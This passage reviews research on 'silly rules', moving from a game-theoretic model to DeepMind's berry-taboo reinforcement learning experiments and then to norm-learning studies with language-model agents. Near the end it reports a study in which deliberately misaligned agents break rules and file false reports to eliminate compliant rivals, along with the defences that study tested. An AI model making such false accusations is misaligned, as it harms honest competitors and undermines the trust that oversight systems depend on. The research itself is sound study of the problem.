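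The next simulation modelled a false alarm. The share of punishers stayed at 60 per cent, but every member's tally dropped to 1.2:0.8, so members were no longer confident. When signalling placed little burden on members, about 75 per cent of the groups with a density of 0.9 still existed after 250 timesteps, with an average population of 50. Fewer of the lower-density groups survived, and those that did lost most of their members before they stabilised.

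That is a clear advantage for dense groups, but they still did badly. An unfounded scare cost them half their members and made one in four groups disappear, even though everyone had reason to stay. Some members presumably left because they were unlucky in their first few partners. Each departure also changes the mix of types among those who remain, but members in the simulation still assume that the mix is fixed. Real people would notice others leaving, which might make a panic worse. How long a doubtful member stays also depends on her patience, and the paper does not give the discount factor for the simulations.

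In the last simulation, groups really did have too few punishers for staying to be worthwhile. Members again had the tally of 1.2:0.8, but only 40 per cent of them were punishers, so a member who stayed lost 0.1 per important interaction on average, before signalling. With c at 0.0005, or about 14 seconds if a victim stands to lose a day's work, most groups with many silly rules collapsed within a few timesteps, while groups with few silly rules took much longer to die out.

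Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count the quick collapse as a success, which they call adaptability. It is one by their standard, because members who leave early avoid further losses and quitting is the only remedy the game offers. In a real village, it might be better to have time to persuade a few neighbours to start enforcing the rules again, or to appoint someone to do it. With 40 punishers in a group of 100, eleven converts would be enough to make membership worthwhile again. If accurate information has led the dense group to scatter before anyone tries this, its members lose the chance. Silly rules would still be useful for showing people that enforcement needed repair, but the simulation does not test whether a group that could respond this way would do better with many silly rules or few.

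### Time, effort and visibility

The results, including Proposition 1, depend on the assumption that silly interactions take no time. If a silly interaction took as long as an important one, a group with a density of 0.9 would have only a tenth as many important interactions, and its members would gain 0.01 per interaction, compared with 0.1 for members of a group without silly rules. They would also learn no faster, since every interaction shows a member one partner, whether the rule is silly or important. Their only remaining advantage would be that they could learn while less was at stake.

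Most silly rules fall between these extremes. If each silly interaction took a twentieth as long as an important one, nine of them would together take nearly half as long, and the group would have about 31 per cent fewer important interactions. A greeting probably takes less than a twentieth as long.

Members also never have to follow the silly rules themselves, because the scofflaws who obey or break them are outsiders. The paper describes the simulations as covering groups in which both following and enforcing silly rules are costly, but only punishers bear the cost c. The game doesn't represent the hours that Awá men spend making arrows they never use. Non-punishers would also bear a cost of compliance, so a group would stop being worth belonging to at a lower density.

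The model also simplifies by assuming that members can see how willing their partners are to punish even when nobody breaks a rule. In real life, enforcement is mostly visible when somebody misbehaves. If everyone in a village wears black to funerals, an observer can't tell whether they would scold a man in white or say nothing, since they may wear black only out of habit. If one interaction in twenty involves a breach, a member sees half a breach on average in ten interactions, whereas in the model she would get ten observations. Silly rules therefore help her more if people sometimes break them.

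Members in the model know which rules are silly, but real people often don't, as with the cooks who put ash in their maize. The distinction between silly and important rules is central to the advice that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give to designers of AI systems. It matters less than one might expect for learning about enforcement, because a member learns about her neighbours from whether they would enforce a rule, and she can do this without knowing what the rule is for. Not knowing affects only how much she thinks is at stake. If she believes that all ten interactions in a timestep are important when only one is, she overestimates the benefits of membership tenfold and may put up with costs that would otherwise make her leave.

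### Enforcement that does not carry over

The model's most important assumption is that a punisher punishes every kind of violation, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not vary it in their simulations. Under this assumption, the colleague who objects to a missing "best regards" is certain to object to a broken promise, and each silly interaction is as informative as an important one. Köster and colleagues point out that silly and important rules are clearly strongly connected in abstract set-ups of this kind, where punishing is a single action that an agent can simply choose.

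Suppose instead that willingness to punish is specific to each kind of rule. Some members care about clothes and others about theft, so the share who enforce dress codes gives no information about the share who would act against a thief. In a group with a density of 0.9, a worried member still has ten interactions in a timestep, but on average only one is informative about theft. That one has a 40 per cent chance of pushing her estimate below a half, as it would with no silly rules, and on average she waits just as long for the next. The other nine give her no useful information, and if she is a punisher she loses c in each of them. Silly rules then lower payoffs without any benefit in every scenario, as they do in the stable baseline.

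The proof of Proposition 2 fails at the same point. During the trial period, a member expects to see only √(1 − d) interactions under important rules. In the original proof this was an advantage because she risked very little. Now she learns only from those interactions, so the trial becomes useless as density rises. The value of perfect information stays roughly what it was without silly rules.

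The truth is probably somewhere in between, and the evidence gives some support to both sides. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* found that participants applied ways of punishing that they had observed to violations they had not. But Bone, Silva and Raihani (2014), in *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties*, found that bystanders in an economic game punished unusual behaviour no more than typical behaviour, and *Choosy Moral Punishers* describes people as selective about which norms they will enforce. The model also uses the same c for every rule, but frowning at a hat is much safer than confronting a thief, so many people who enforce silly rules may not be willing to enforce important ones.

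Silly rules could be informative even if the people who enforce them aren't the ones who enforce important rules. The share of people who object to bad manners and the share who would act against a thief may tend to rise and fall together, perhaps because both depend on how much people care about the village. If so, watching how people respond to bad manners is a reasonable way to keep track of both. This method would fail if something affected only one of them, such as a gang that made people afraid to confront thieves but not to scold one another about clothes. A member who relied on the scolding would then stay in the village too long.

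A loose connection between the enforcement of silly rules and serious ones limits how much silly rules can teach. Suppose a member has watched enough greetings to know that exactly 60 per cent of her neighbours would correct a rude one. If the share who would act on a serious wrong differs from this by a normally distributed amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ten percentage points, there is a 16 per cent chance that fewer than half would protect her, and watching more greetings cannot reduce it. Each additional silly rule adds the same enforcement burden, so beyond some density a group would take on more enforcement and learn nothing from it.

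## Reinforcement learning experiments with a harmless berry made taboo

In the 2018 model, punishing takes no skill, because a punisher only has to announce that she will act. Real people can punish badly by scolding the wrong person, or by quarreling for so long that they lose more than the rule was worth to them. Raphael Köster and Joel Leibo, of the AI company DeepMind, joined Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield to study groups whose members have to learn how to punish. They released a preprint in January 2020 and, with two more DeepMind colleagues, published the final article in the journal PNAS in January 2022.

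Köster and colleagues used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several artificial agents learn at the same time in a shared environment, each by trial and error from its own rewards. In a summary on DeepMind's website, they contrast this with game theory, where the modeler has to know or assume how everyone's choices combine into payoffs. Instead of choosing directly whether to punish, their agents can turn, step forward or fire a beam, and they have to learn which sequences of these moves are worth making.

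### A world of berries

The agents live on a grid of 33 by 12 squares, scattered with berries of 24 colours. Each agent sees only the 15 by 15 squares around it, as raw pixels. An agent that steps onto a berry eats it and earns 4 points. Berries grow back fast enough that agents hardly compete for them.

Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 steps after an agent eats one. From then on, each berry that agent eats earns 1 point instead of 4. Neither the poisoned agent nor the others can see that it has been poisoned. Köster and colleagues mention no cure, so the effect presumably lasts until the end of the 1,000-step episode, when the world resets.

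Each episode uses eight agents picked at random from a population of twelve. Every agent has its own neural network, which starts with random settings and learns only from that agent's rewards. At each step the network outputs an action and a prediction of future reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network according to how far the prediction was off. The agents start with no concept of a rule or a violation. Training ran for about a billion steps, equivalent to a million episodes.

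Each population trained under one of three sets of rules. In the "no rules" condition, no berry is taboo. In the "important rule" condition, the poisonous berry is taboo, and in the "silly rule" condition, one harmless berry is taboo as well. An agent that eats a taboo berry becomes marked, and the other agents see it in a different colour. It can't see its own mark, because it could then immediately learn which berry caused the mark. The mark disappears once another agent hits the marked agent with the beam.

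Unless the agents have learned for themselves which berry is poisonous, they cannot tell which of the two taboos protects them. They are in the same position as the cooks who put ash in their maize.

### Why the poison is hard to discover

Working out which earlier action caused a later reward or loss is known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent eats a berry every five steps, since Köster and colleagues do not state the real rate. By the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten about twenty more berries, any of which might be the cause. If all 24 colours are equally common and the agent eats whatever it finds, it has a 92 per cent chance of eating a pink berry within the first 300 steps. Almost every episode then ends with a long run of 1-point berries, whatever else the agent did, so it has few episodes without poisoning to compare them with.

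The agents value a reward 1 per cent less for each step they have to wait, so a point that arrives after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 now. At a rate of one berry every five steps, eating a pink berry earns 4 points, but the poison removes future rewards worth about 22 points at the moment of eating. An agent that knew what pink berries did would avoid them despite this discounting.

The training method adds to the difficulty because the agents learn from stretches of play 100 steps long, exactly the length of the delay. The pink berry and the first 1-point berry therefore never fall in the same stretch. The agent can connect them only by predicting future reward at the end of a stretch, and this works only if its network remembers the pink berry.

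Köster and colleagues found that agents without rules did not spend less time poisoned as training went on. Agents that learned from longer stretches of experience might have done better, which would have made a taboo less useful to them. The taboo's value in this simulation depends partly on how long a stretch the designers chose.

A taboo shortens the delay between eating a berry and its consequences. If others punish an agent within a few steps of it eating a pink berry, the agent loses 35 points before it has eaten much else.

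### What a punishment costs

An agent that fires the beam at another agent loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, the punisher also receives the 35 points the target lost, much as medieval Icelanders could take an outlaw's property.

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss or gain | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

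Punishment always lowers the group's total score at first. The group can recover the loss only later, if punishment teaches agents to avoid the poison. An agent earns 3 more points for each berry it eats while unpoisoned than while poisoned. To make up for the loss, a correct punishment has to lead agents to eat about seven berries unpoisoned that they would otherwise have eaten while poisoned, and a misdirected one more than eighteen.

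That is a modest target. An agent that finds a berry every five steps and never eats a pink one earns 800 points in an episode. If it eats a pink one at step 50, the poison takes effect at step 150 and the agent loses 510 of those points. Preventing one such poisoning makes up for the points the group loses on 25 correct punishments, but on only nine misdirected ones. The beam doesn't cure the poison, so an agent that has just been hit has usually lost its points already. The group recovers its losses in later episodes, when that agent has learned to leave pink berries alone.

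The same point values determine the individual agents' incentives. Firing at others without checking for the mark gains points on average only if more than 57 per cent of the targets are marked. Hitting a marked agent earns 15 points, slightly less than eating four berries, so chasing a violator across the grid isn't worthwhile if the agent could have eaten four berries in that time. An agent that gains 4 points from a harmless taboo berry does better to eat it unless the chance of being punished, and losing 35 points, is above about one in nine.

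Punishing is more attractive while poison is common. A poisoned agent's berries are worth only 1 point each, so a correct punishment is worth fifteen of them. An agent can't see that it is poisoned, but training would still tend to reward punishers more in a population where many agents are poisoned. If so, enforcement becomes less worthwhile as it succeeds, because there are fewer violators to punish and healthy agents get more points from berries.

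### The order in which the agents learned

The agents first learned to stop punishing at random. At the start they fired at anyone, which reduced the reward of both shooter and target. The number of shots at unmarked agents soon dropped, and it dropped fastest in the populations without rules, where firing the beam is never rewarded.

In the populations with a taboo, the agents then learned to punish marked agents. Correct punishments rose steeply and then fell. Agents spent steadily less time marked throughout, but this could have happened without anyone obeying the taboo, because agents who punish quickly also remove marks quickly. The number of taboo berries eaten fell at the same time as the number of correct punishments, which suggests that agents did learn to obey.

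Compliance came last because an agent can't learn to avoid the taboo berry until enough of the others have learned to find a marked agent, walk up to it and aim at it. Before then, most violators go unpunished, so eating the berry seems worthwhile.

Populations with a second, harmless taboo berry ate more taboo berries early on than populations with one taboo, as one would expect with twice as many around, and their agents punished one another more. Later they spent less time poisoned and even ate fewer taboo berries in total.

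### How much the harmless taboo helped

Collective return measures how well a group does overall. It is the sum of all members' rewards after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. Avoiding poison doesn't necessarily raise it, because agents could avoid pink berries by standing still, or lose more by punishing one another than they gained from better berries. After the first phase of learning, collective return was higher with either set of taboos than with none, so groups gained more from enforcement than they lost to it.

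Köster and colleagues then compared 15 populations with one taboo and 15 with two, over ten successive periods of training.

| Period of training | Advantage of two taboos over one | p | Significant after correcting for ten comparisons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | t(28) = 3.94 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Fifth | t(28) = 3.26 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Sixth | t(28) = 2.43 | 0.022 | No |

In the other seven periods the difference was not significant. Where it was significant, it was large compared with the variation between populations. With 15 populations in each group, the t value for the fourth period corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. If returns were normally distributed, a random population with two taboos would earn more than a random population with one about 85 per cent of the time.

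Köster and colleagues point out in their 2020 conference abstract that the gain did not last, and they suggest two possible reasons. One is that a rule with no material function keeps reducing rewards after everyone has learned what it could teach. The other is that the agents avoided poison in clumsy ways, for example by moving more slowly, and so ate fewer good berries too. Populations with two taboos did not end up with higher rewards, even though they went on spending less time poisoned.

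### Does early punishment lead to later compliance?

The two groups of populations differed only in the additional taboo, so the taboo caused the gain within this simulated world. It is harder to show that it did so by giving agents more practice at punishing. Köster and colleagues tested this by comparing populations that had the same rules, to see whether the amount of punishment in the first fifth of training was related to the time agents spent poisoned in the next fifth.

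The researchers also tested the agents one at a time. They copied each agent's network at 20 evenly spaced points in training and put the copy in a small black room, facing a single object. The object was a pink berry, the harmless taboo berry, one of four ordinary berries, or a marked agent. They recorded how many steps the agent took to eat or shoot the object, up to 30, and repeated each test 20 times. The agents did not learn during these tests.

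In these rooms, agents from both taboo conditions came to avoid the pink berry, while agents trained without rules did not. Agents trained with the harmless taboo also avoided the harmless berry. They avoided the pink berry more, and shot the marked agent sooner, than agents trained with one taboo. The agents had never been in such a room before, so they must have learned something about the objects themselves, not just a route around the grid.

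The correlations across the 15 populations in each condition were as follows.

| Early punishment and later poisoning | One taboo | Two taboos |
|---|---|---|
| In the full game: punishments, then time spent poisoned | r = −0.79, p = 0.0004 | r = −0.39, p = 0.15 |
| Alone in the room: speed in shooting a marked agent, then speed in eating the pink berry | r = −0.86, p < 0.0001 | r = −0.46, p = 0.085 |

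The correlations for populations with one taboo are strong and support the claim that enforcement leads to compliance, but those populations had no silly rule. The correlations for populations with two taboos point the same way but could be due to chance. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) give a plausible reason why these are not stronger in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a manuscript between the preprint and the article. Nearly all the populations with two taboos punished a great deal early on, so they differed too little to produce a strong correlation.

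Some populations may learn faster than others, which would make them quicker both to punish violators and to avoid the poison, even if neither skill helped with the other. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation in the full game could be confounded because all the agents react to one another, and they present the tests in the empty room as the remedy. Those tests show what each agent has learned without others there to influence it. But a fast-learning population would do well in both tests, so they don't rule out learning speed as the explanation.

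The tests also lack an unmarked agent to compare with the marked one, so a quick shot could come from an agent that shoots at anybody. This is unlikely, because agents in the full game learned early to stop hitting unmarked neighbours.

Researchers could test the effect of practice directly by marking a few agents at random, even though they had eaten nothing forbidden. This would give the others more practice at punishing without adding a harmless taboo. If these populations learned to avoid poison as quickly as those with two taboos, practice would be enough to explain the gain. Another experiment could put experienced punishers among agents who don't yet know which berries are taboo. Köster and colleagues report neither experiment.

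### Why practice with one rule helps with another

Their explanation depends on a difference between enforcing a rule and complying with it. To punish a violator, an agent has to get close, aim and fire. These actions are the same whichever berry the violator ate, so an agent that has practised enforcing one rule can enforce the other. To comply, an agent has to recognise the forbidden berry before eating it, and learning to avoid green berries doesn't teach it anything about pink ones.

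The harmless taboo gives agents more violations to punish, so they become better at punishing. Violators then lose points sooner and more reliably. Reinforcement learning works best when consequences are quick and certain, so agents learn to avoid every taboo berry faster, including the poisonous one.

On this account, violations of a silly rule are valuable because they let agents unknowingly practise enforcement with little loss. Every pink berry that an agent eats gives the others a chance to practise, but in the example above the eater also loses 510 points. A harmless taboo berry provides the same chance, and the group loses only 20 points when the eater is correctly punished.

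A group could instead get more practice from a longer list of important rules, which would also protect it. The 2021 manuscript, but not the article, answers that people often don't know what causes harm, which they would need to know to add an important rule, whereas they can invent a silly rule whenever they need one. This reply is good but limited, because nobody in the simulation invents rules, and it is doubtful that people invent them in order to practise.

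Unlike the information account of 2018, the practice account does not require agents to estimate at the start how many others will punish, because none of them can punish competently yet. Both accounts could be true of the same village. A newcomer may learn from greetings that her neighbours enforce rules, and also learn how to rebuke someone without starting a fight.

### What the game supplies

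The game's design settles much of what people would have to work out for themselves. Its program sets which berries are taboo and marks every violator without error. Köster and colleagues compare this to the Lawspeaker's role in medieval Iceland. The agents never disagree about what counts as a violation, and they don't have to witness one, because the violator carries the mark until another agent punishes it. In a real village, someone who missed a funeral couldn't tell by looking at people afterward who had broken a rule against wearing white.

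The mark also looks the same for both taboos, which matters for the claim that enforcement skill transfers. Enforcing a rule requires recognising violations, and for people that skill is specific to the rule. Someone who can spot a badly tied headscarf may not know how to spot a dishonest set of scales. In the berry world, violators of either taboo have the same colour, so agents that had learned to shoot agents of that colour could enforce a second taboo with no further learning. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who enforce dress codes would also act against thieves.

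A narrower form of the claim still holds. Some of the skills needed to rebuke others do carry over, such as choosing the moment, judging whether bystanders will help and keeping one's temper. Finding out whether these are the difficult parts would require studying people. The simulation could still test a version of the claim by giving each taboo its own mark, so that the agents had to learn that both marks call for the same response.

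The reward for punishing is just as artificial. Each correct punishment earns 15 points, so the berry world has none of Henrich and Boyd's second-order free riders. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is "exogenously determined and hefty". They say they have shown only that agents learn faster that punishing is rewarded when more rules give them opportunities to practise, not that punishment would evolve. They conjecture that if the game also marked agents who let a violation pass, the others would learn to punish them too, but they did not test this.

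Köster and colleagues are also cautious about how silly rules originated. An evolutionary account would have to show that the advantage individuals gain by ignoring silly rules is unlikely to outweigh the benefit to the group. They think selection between groups would act on the general tendency to punish whatever the group forbids, rather than on single rules. Groups with that tendency would end up with both silly and important rules. This makes silly rules easier to explain, but the benefit of practicing enforcement on them then explains less, since punishment would spread for other reasons.

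The simulated populations also differ from villages in that all twelve agents start untrained and learn to punish at the same time, so a shortage of practice delays the whole group. A child in a village grows up among adults who already enforce the rules competently. They respond quickly to any taboo she breaks, so she can learn to comply without anybody needing more practice. But a village always has some members who are still learning, so a gain that fades in a population of permanent members might continue where children keep arriving. An experiment that replaced agents one at a time with untrained ones could show which effect is larger.

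The society also had only twelve agents. Köster and colleagues assume the results would carry over to larger populations and say future work has to check this.

### From the preprint to the article

The article leaves out some of the preprint's findings. In 2020, Köster and colleagues ran additional experiments that varied group size, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison took effect. Their conference abstract says that the silly rule helped more in larger groups and where credit assignment was harder because there were more types of berry or a longer delay. They suggest that in a crowded world a marked agent is always nearby and agents see more violations. But in the preprint, the rule's advantage did not rise steadily with any of the three variables. This makes it difficult to predict how the result would change in a different setting, let alone among people.

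The preprint also describes relapses, in which agents that had learned not to punish unmarked neighbours began doing so again. This happened only in populations with one taboo, so preventing relapses could be another benefit of silly rules. One possible explanation is that once nearly everyone avoids pink berries, marked agents become so rare that the networks lose the ability to tell them from unmarked ones. A harmless taboo that agents still break from time to time would give the networks continued practice. Each misdirected shot loses the group 55 points, so a relapse could lower its score considerably. The article does not mention relapses, so the preprint is the only evidence for them.

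The tests in the empty room and the full statement of the practice account came later, in the 2021 manuscript. For populations with two taboos in the full game, the correlation is r = −0.5 (p = 0.057) in that manuscript and a clearly weaker r = −0.39 (p = 0.15) in the published article. Neither reaches the usual threshold of 0.05. The figure for one taboo is the same in both versions.

The t values for collective return have not changed since the preprint, but the earlier versions call the periods the third, fourth and fifth, and mention a sixth once. The authors may at first have numbered the periods from zero.

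The emphasis also changed. In 2020 and 2021, Köster and colleagues ended by warning that the group's gain appeared only in the middle of training, and the 2021 manuscript adds that the costs of a silly rule are "a strong counterweight" to its usefulness in the real world. The article still reports the gain as temporary in its results, but its discussion omits the warning, and its abstract says only that the additional taboo "further improves overall returns". Read alone, the abstract makes the result look stronger than it was.

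### Replications and variations

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the berry result. Köster and colleagues have put the learning curves behind their plots online, so others can check the statistics. Training new populations, perhaps with a different learning algorithm or longer stretches of play, would test the result better, because the poison delay and the training method are closely matched.

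In a related study, *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), agents learn from others' punishments what their group disapproves of, and can settle on a norm that none of them prefers. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer their group's rules, and arbitrary rules sometimes emerge spontaneously. *NormGym* (2026) places a newcomer in a community with a hidden arbitrary norm, and cites the berry experiments for the idea of a silly rule. None of the three tests whether adding a pointless rule helps a group enforce a useful one.

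No published learning experiment seems to have varied the number of silly rules. Köster and colleagues always used either none or one. If the two taboo berries are equally common, they compared densities of 0 and about 0.5, whereas the 2018 model covers densities up to 0.95. This is a serious gap for a theory meant to explain why societies have so many silly rules, because a benefit from the first one doesn't imply a benefit from the tenth. Agents probably need only so much practice, and each new taboo leaves them one fewer colour to eat. If 22 of the 23 harmless colours were taboo, agents would spend most of their time walking between the few berries they could safely eat, so the gain must turn into a loss somewhere between one silly rule and 22.

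## Simulations in which the agents work out the rules themselves

In the berry experiments, the program set which berries were taboo, marked every violator and rewarded agents for punishing them. Human groups have to work all this out themselves. Later simulations leave more of it to the agents, so researchers can test whether arbitrary rules arise without a designer, whether they last, and whether they help or harm the group.

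### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Eugene Vinitsky, Raphael Köster and colleagues at DeepMind start with agents that have no list of forbidden acts. An agent can punish any other agent within range by firing a beam at it, and the whole group sees who fired at whom. If an agent could have fired and didn't, the others count that as approval. From this record, each agent trains a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish the agent now in view.

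A prediction alone gives an agent no reason to act, so Vinitsky and colleagues add an internal reward. An agent gains a small reward for firing when its classifier puts the chance of punishment at one half or more, and loses twice as much for firing when the chance is lower. It gains and loses nothing if it doesn't fire. In their main environment the reward is 0.2 points and an ordinary berry is worth 1, so a correct punishment is worth a fifth of a berry, compared with nearly four berries in the taboo experiments.

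Sixteen agents share 384 berry sites in that environment, and they can replant any site as red, green or blue. Berries of each colour grow faster when that colour occupies more sites. Half the agents get 2 points from a red berry and 1 from any other. The rest get 2 points from a green berry and 1 from any other. The group does best by planting a single colour, but its members prefer different colours, and each would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so the others can see which ones aren't planting.

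Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier and the motive converged on one colour more than groups of ordinary learning agents did, and they earned more even after subtracting the losses from being punished. They did not punish more often, but agents were more likely to be punished for turning grey or planting the wrong colour. A second environment, in which agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, gave a similar result over ten runs, although the agents there did punish more often.

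Groups magnified whatever pattern of punishment appeared early, and often settled on blue. The growth rule gives a rough estimate of how much they lost as a result. If agents ate berries as soon as they grew, a field of one colour would produce three times as many berries as an even mix. Taking the agents' tastes into account, a blue field would be worth about 2.25 times as much to the group as the mix, and a red or green one about 3.4 times. Switching from blue to red would double the earnings of half the agents and leave the others no worse off, apart from the work of replanting. Yet the blue groups mostly stayed blue, with a little drift.

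Blue planting, however, is not a silly rule, because although its content is arbitrary, following it makes everyone's berries grow faster. Like driving on the left, it is useful because everybody does the same thing. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses such conventions mathematically, using the example of traffic lights, which each driver benefits from obeying as long as the others do.

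Something closer to a silly rule appeared by accident in an earlier version of the environment. When a group had nearly finished planting one colour, few sites were left to convert, so hard-working agents turned grey after eating and looked like shirkers. They learned to recolour berries rapidly just to avoid being taken for shirkers. The group was in effect enforcing a rule against being grey after the rule had stopped doing any good, and members wasted effort following it. Vinitsky and colleagues removed the problem by making agents turn grey less often as one colour took over. They mention it only as a design detail and do not report how much it harmed the group.

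Vinitsky and colleagues also had to freeze each classifier after a fixed amount of training. When the classifiers kept learning in the pollution environment, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They could not establish why, but they suggest that a classifier may forget how the group treats an offence once nobody commits it. This resembles the relapses in the 2020 berry preprint, and a harmless taboo might help here too, though they did not try one. The freeze also weakens their evidence that norms persist, since the agents' idea of what deserves punishment could no longer change.

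### Inferring rules from what others do

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan simulate agents that work out the rules by watching one another, without any punishment. Each agent assumes that all the others know a common set of rules and mostly follow it. If an agent walks past an apple it would presumably like to eat, an observer has some evidence of a rule against taking it.

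The agents pick apples beside a river, and the apples grow more slowly when the river gets dirty. Each agent has a marked territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The observer considers 68 possible rules, including "don't enter another agent's territory", "clean the river if you look like a cleaner and it is more than 30 per cent dirty" and "don't move while facing east". It initially gives each rule a probability of 5 per cent. The agents are designed to find it unpleasant to break a rule they believe in, so they comply without enforcement.

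A learner placed among three experienced agents that followed five useful rules picked up most of the rules within 300 steps, while agents that learn from punishment by trial and error need millions of steps. Groups with these rules earned more and kept their apple fields from dying.

The learner also acquired rules that nobody was following. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real rules on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it accepted were real, or roughly four real rules and nine spurious ones. Some of the spurious rules were near-duplicates, such as a rule about a 40 per cent dirty river alongside one about a 30 per cent dirty river. Others came from coincidence. The other agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never became more than 55 per cent dirty. Since nobody ever moved while it was dirtier than that, the learner concluded that moving then was forbidden.

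### How a useless rule can take hold

The rule against moving while facing east shows how such a belief can start from nothing and spread. An observer updates its belief by multiplying the odds that the rule exists by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(what the agent did, if the rule exists) / P(what it did, if not)

Suppose that without the rule, an agent facing east would move half the time. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's settings, an agent loses 1 point for breaking a prohibition it believes in, as much as it gains from an apple. In the observer's model, each point lost makes an action about 2.7 times less likely relative to the alternatives. If later consequences are ignored, an agent that believed in the rule would therefore stay put 73 per cent of the time. Each time the agent stays put, the odds in favour of the rule are multiplied by 0.73/0.5, or about 1.46.

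Now take three agents, A, B and C, who start with no rules. When they are unsure about a rule, they try it out for 15 steps at a time, with a probability equal to their belief in it. If each believes in this rule at 5 per cent, at least one of the three will be trying it in about one 15-step stretch in seven. Suppose A tries it and stands still for eight steps while facing east, and later B and then C do the same.

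| | A's belief | B's belief | C's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| After A stands still for eight steps | 5% | 52% | 52% |
| After B does the same | 52% | 52% | 96% |
| After C does the same | 96% | 96% | 96% |

After A's eight steps, B and C each have an even chance of trying the rule in their next stretch, which makes a repeat much more likely. By the end, all three have passed the 95 per cent threshold that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use for accepting a rule, though none has been punished or gained anything.

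Most of these beginnings fail. Each time an agent moves while facing east, the odds for a rule against it fall by nearly half, so two moves more than undo three steps of standing still. But with 68 candidate rules and three agents trying out several at once, some rules will catch on by chance. The ban on moving while facing east apparently emerged in six of the 13 runs that started with no rules. (The paper prints the frequency as "0.46%", which must mean a share of 0.46, since even one run in 13 is almost 8 per cent.) A ban on moving when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty apparently emerged in eight runs, as did a useful rule about cleaning the river.

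A newcomer who joined A, B and C would also start at 5 per cent, but would see agents who hardly ever moved while facing east. Sixteen such steps would convince it, and it could then pass the rule on after the others had gone. That it could pass on a useless rule is an inference from the model, because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested inheritance only with their five useful rules, replacing agents that died with untrained ones. A rule against eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties such as cleaning the river faded even when agents lived for 600 steps, because each duty applied to one role and came up only occasionally, so newcomers saw few examples. A useless ban on something everybody would otherwise do all the time should therefore be easier to inherit than a useful duty that seldom arises.

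These useless rules probably reduce the groups' harvest, since an agent that may not move while facing east will reach fewer apples. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan do not measure the loss. They cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' argument that silly rules can help stabilise a group's norms, but the simulated agents cannot benefit in that way because there is no enforcement to learn about or practise. Strictly speaking, the rules are shared beliefs about what others do rather than norms.

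### Groups of language models

Agents that act alike may share a rule, or each may be copying the others. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities among language models in *Behavior is Not Enough*. Twelve agents played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Each agent received 10 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. For each token an agent puts in, it gets back only 0.4, but the group as a whole gets back 1.6. After each round, the experimenters privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable.

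The agents' answers converged over the game, more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable. In groups that answered these questions but had no discussion or choice of partners, the spread of answers in the last three rounds was 0.32 tokens for the typical contribution and 0.49 for the acceptable one. Agents also tended to move their contributions about a fifth of the way towards what they had called acceptable each round. GPT-4o-mini, however, showed no reliable movement of this kind and gave no view of what was acceptable about a quarter of the time. A group of these agents could appear to have a norm when its members were only doing what was usual.

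Asking the questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, depending on the model, because the experimenters fed the answers back into later prompts. The method therefore partly creates the expectations it measures. The four models are small and were dated by 2026. No group had a pointless rule to follow, so the experiment doesn't show whether such rules would last. Asking agents these questions would still be a useful check in future work, because a pointless rule counts as a norm only if members think others ought to follow it, and behaviour alone can't show that.

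Some evidence suggests that language models object to breaches of norms without being asked to by an experimenter. *MoltNet* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where posts from an automated protocol spread into communities with their own styles of posting. Agents discussed these posts in 30 of the communities and complained about them in 21. Agents also complained in half of the 60 communities that discussed the protocol but had not received its posts, which looks like third-party disapproval. However, the agents may have complained because clutter is a real nuisance, or because their training data contains many human complaints about it.

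An agent loses little by objecting on Moltbook, but where agents compete, one can gain by accusing innocent rivals. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated rival marketing agents, rival chatbots and fishing crews on a shared lake. The agents' prompts contained the rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and any agent could report another. In the simplest version, one report removed the accused from the competition. Half the agents were "bad", and in one set of experiments Ye and Steinhardt made them by training a language model on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which involved reporting.

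These agents broke the rules more often. Among the marketers and chatbots, they also filed so many false reports that the system removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators. On the lake, their reports were mostly accurate. Overfishing directly harms rival crews, so the bad agents there benefited from reporting real violators.

Ye and Steinhardt got better results by having a small language model check reports, and by giving each agent a reputation that falls when its reports turn out to be false. Their most reliable version, which came first or second in 11 of 12 comparisons, gives each further false report more weight than the last. An agent starts with a reputation of 0.67. After one valid report and two false ones, its reputation would be 0.5 if all reports counted equally. In their example setting, where the first false report has triple weight, it is 0.23.

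In the berry world, practice made agents better at punishing the right agents. Among Ye and Steinhardt's agents, practice at reporting could just as well make an agent better at false accusation, and more rules would give it more pretexts. But a silly rule whose breaches are easy to see, such as a required greeting at the top of each post, would let a platform easily find out whose reports it can trust. Ye and Steinhardt used only rules with an obvious purpose, so nobody knows which effect would be larger.

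### What is left of the silly-rule result

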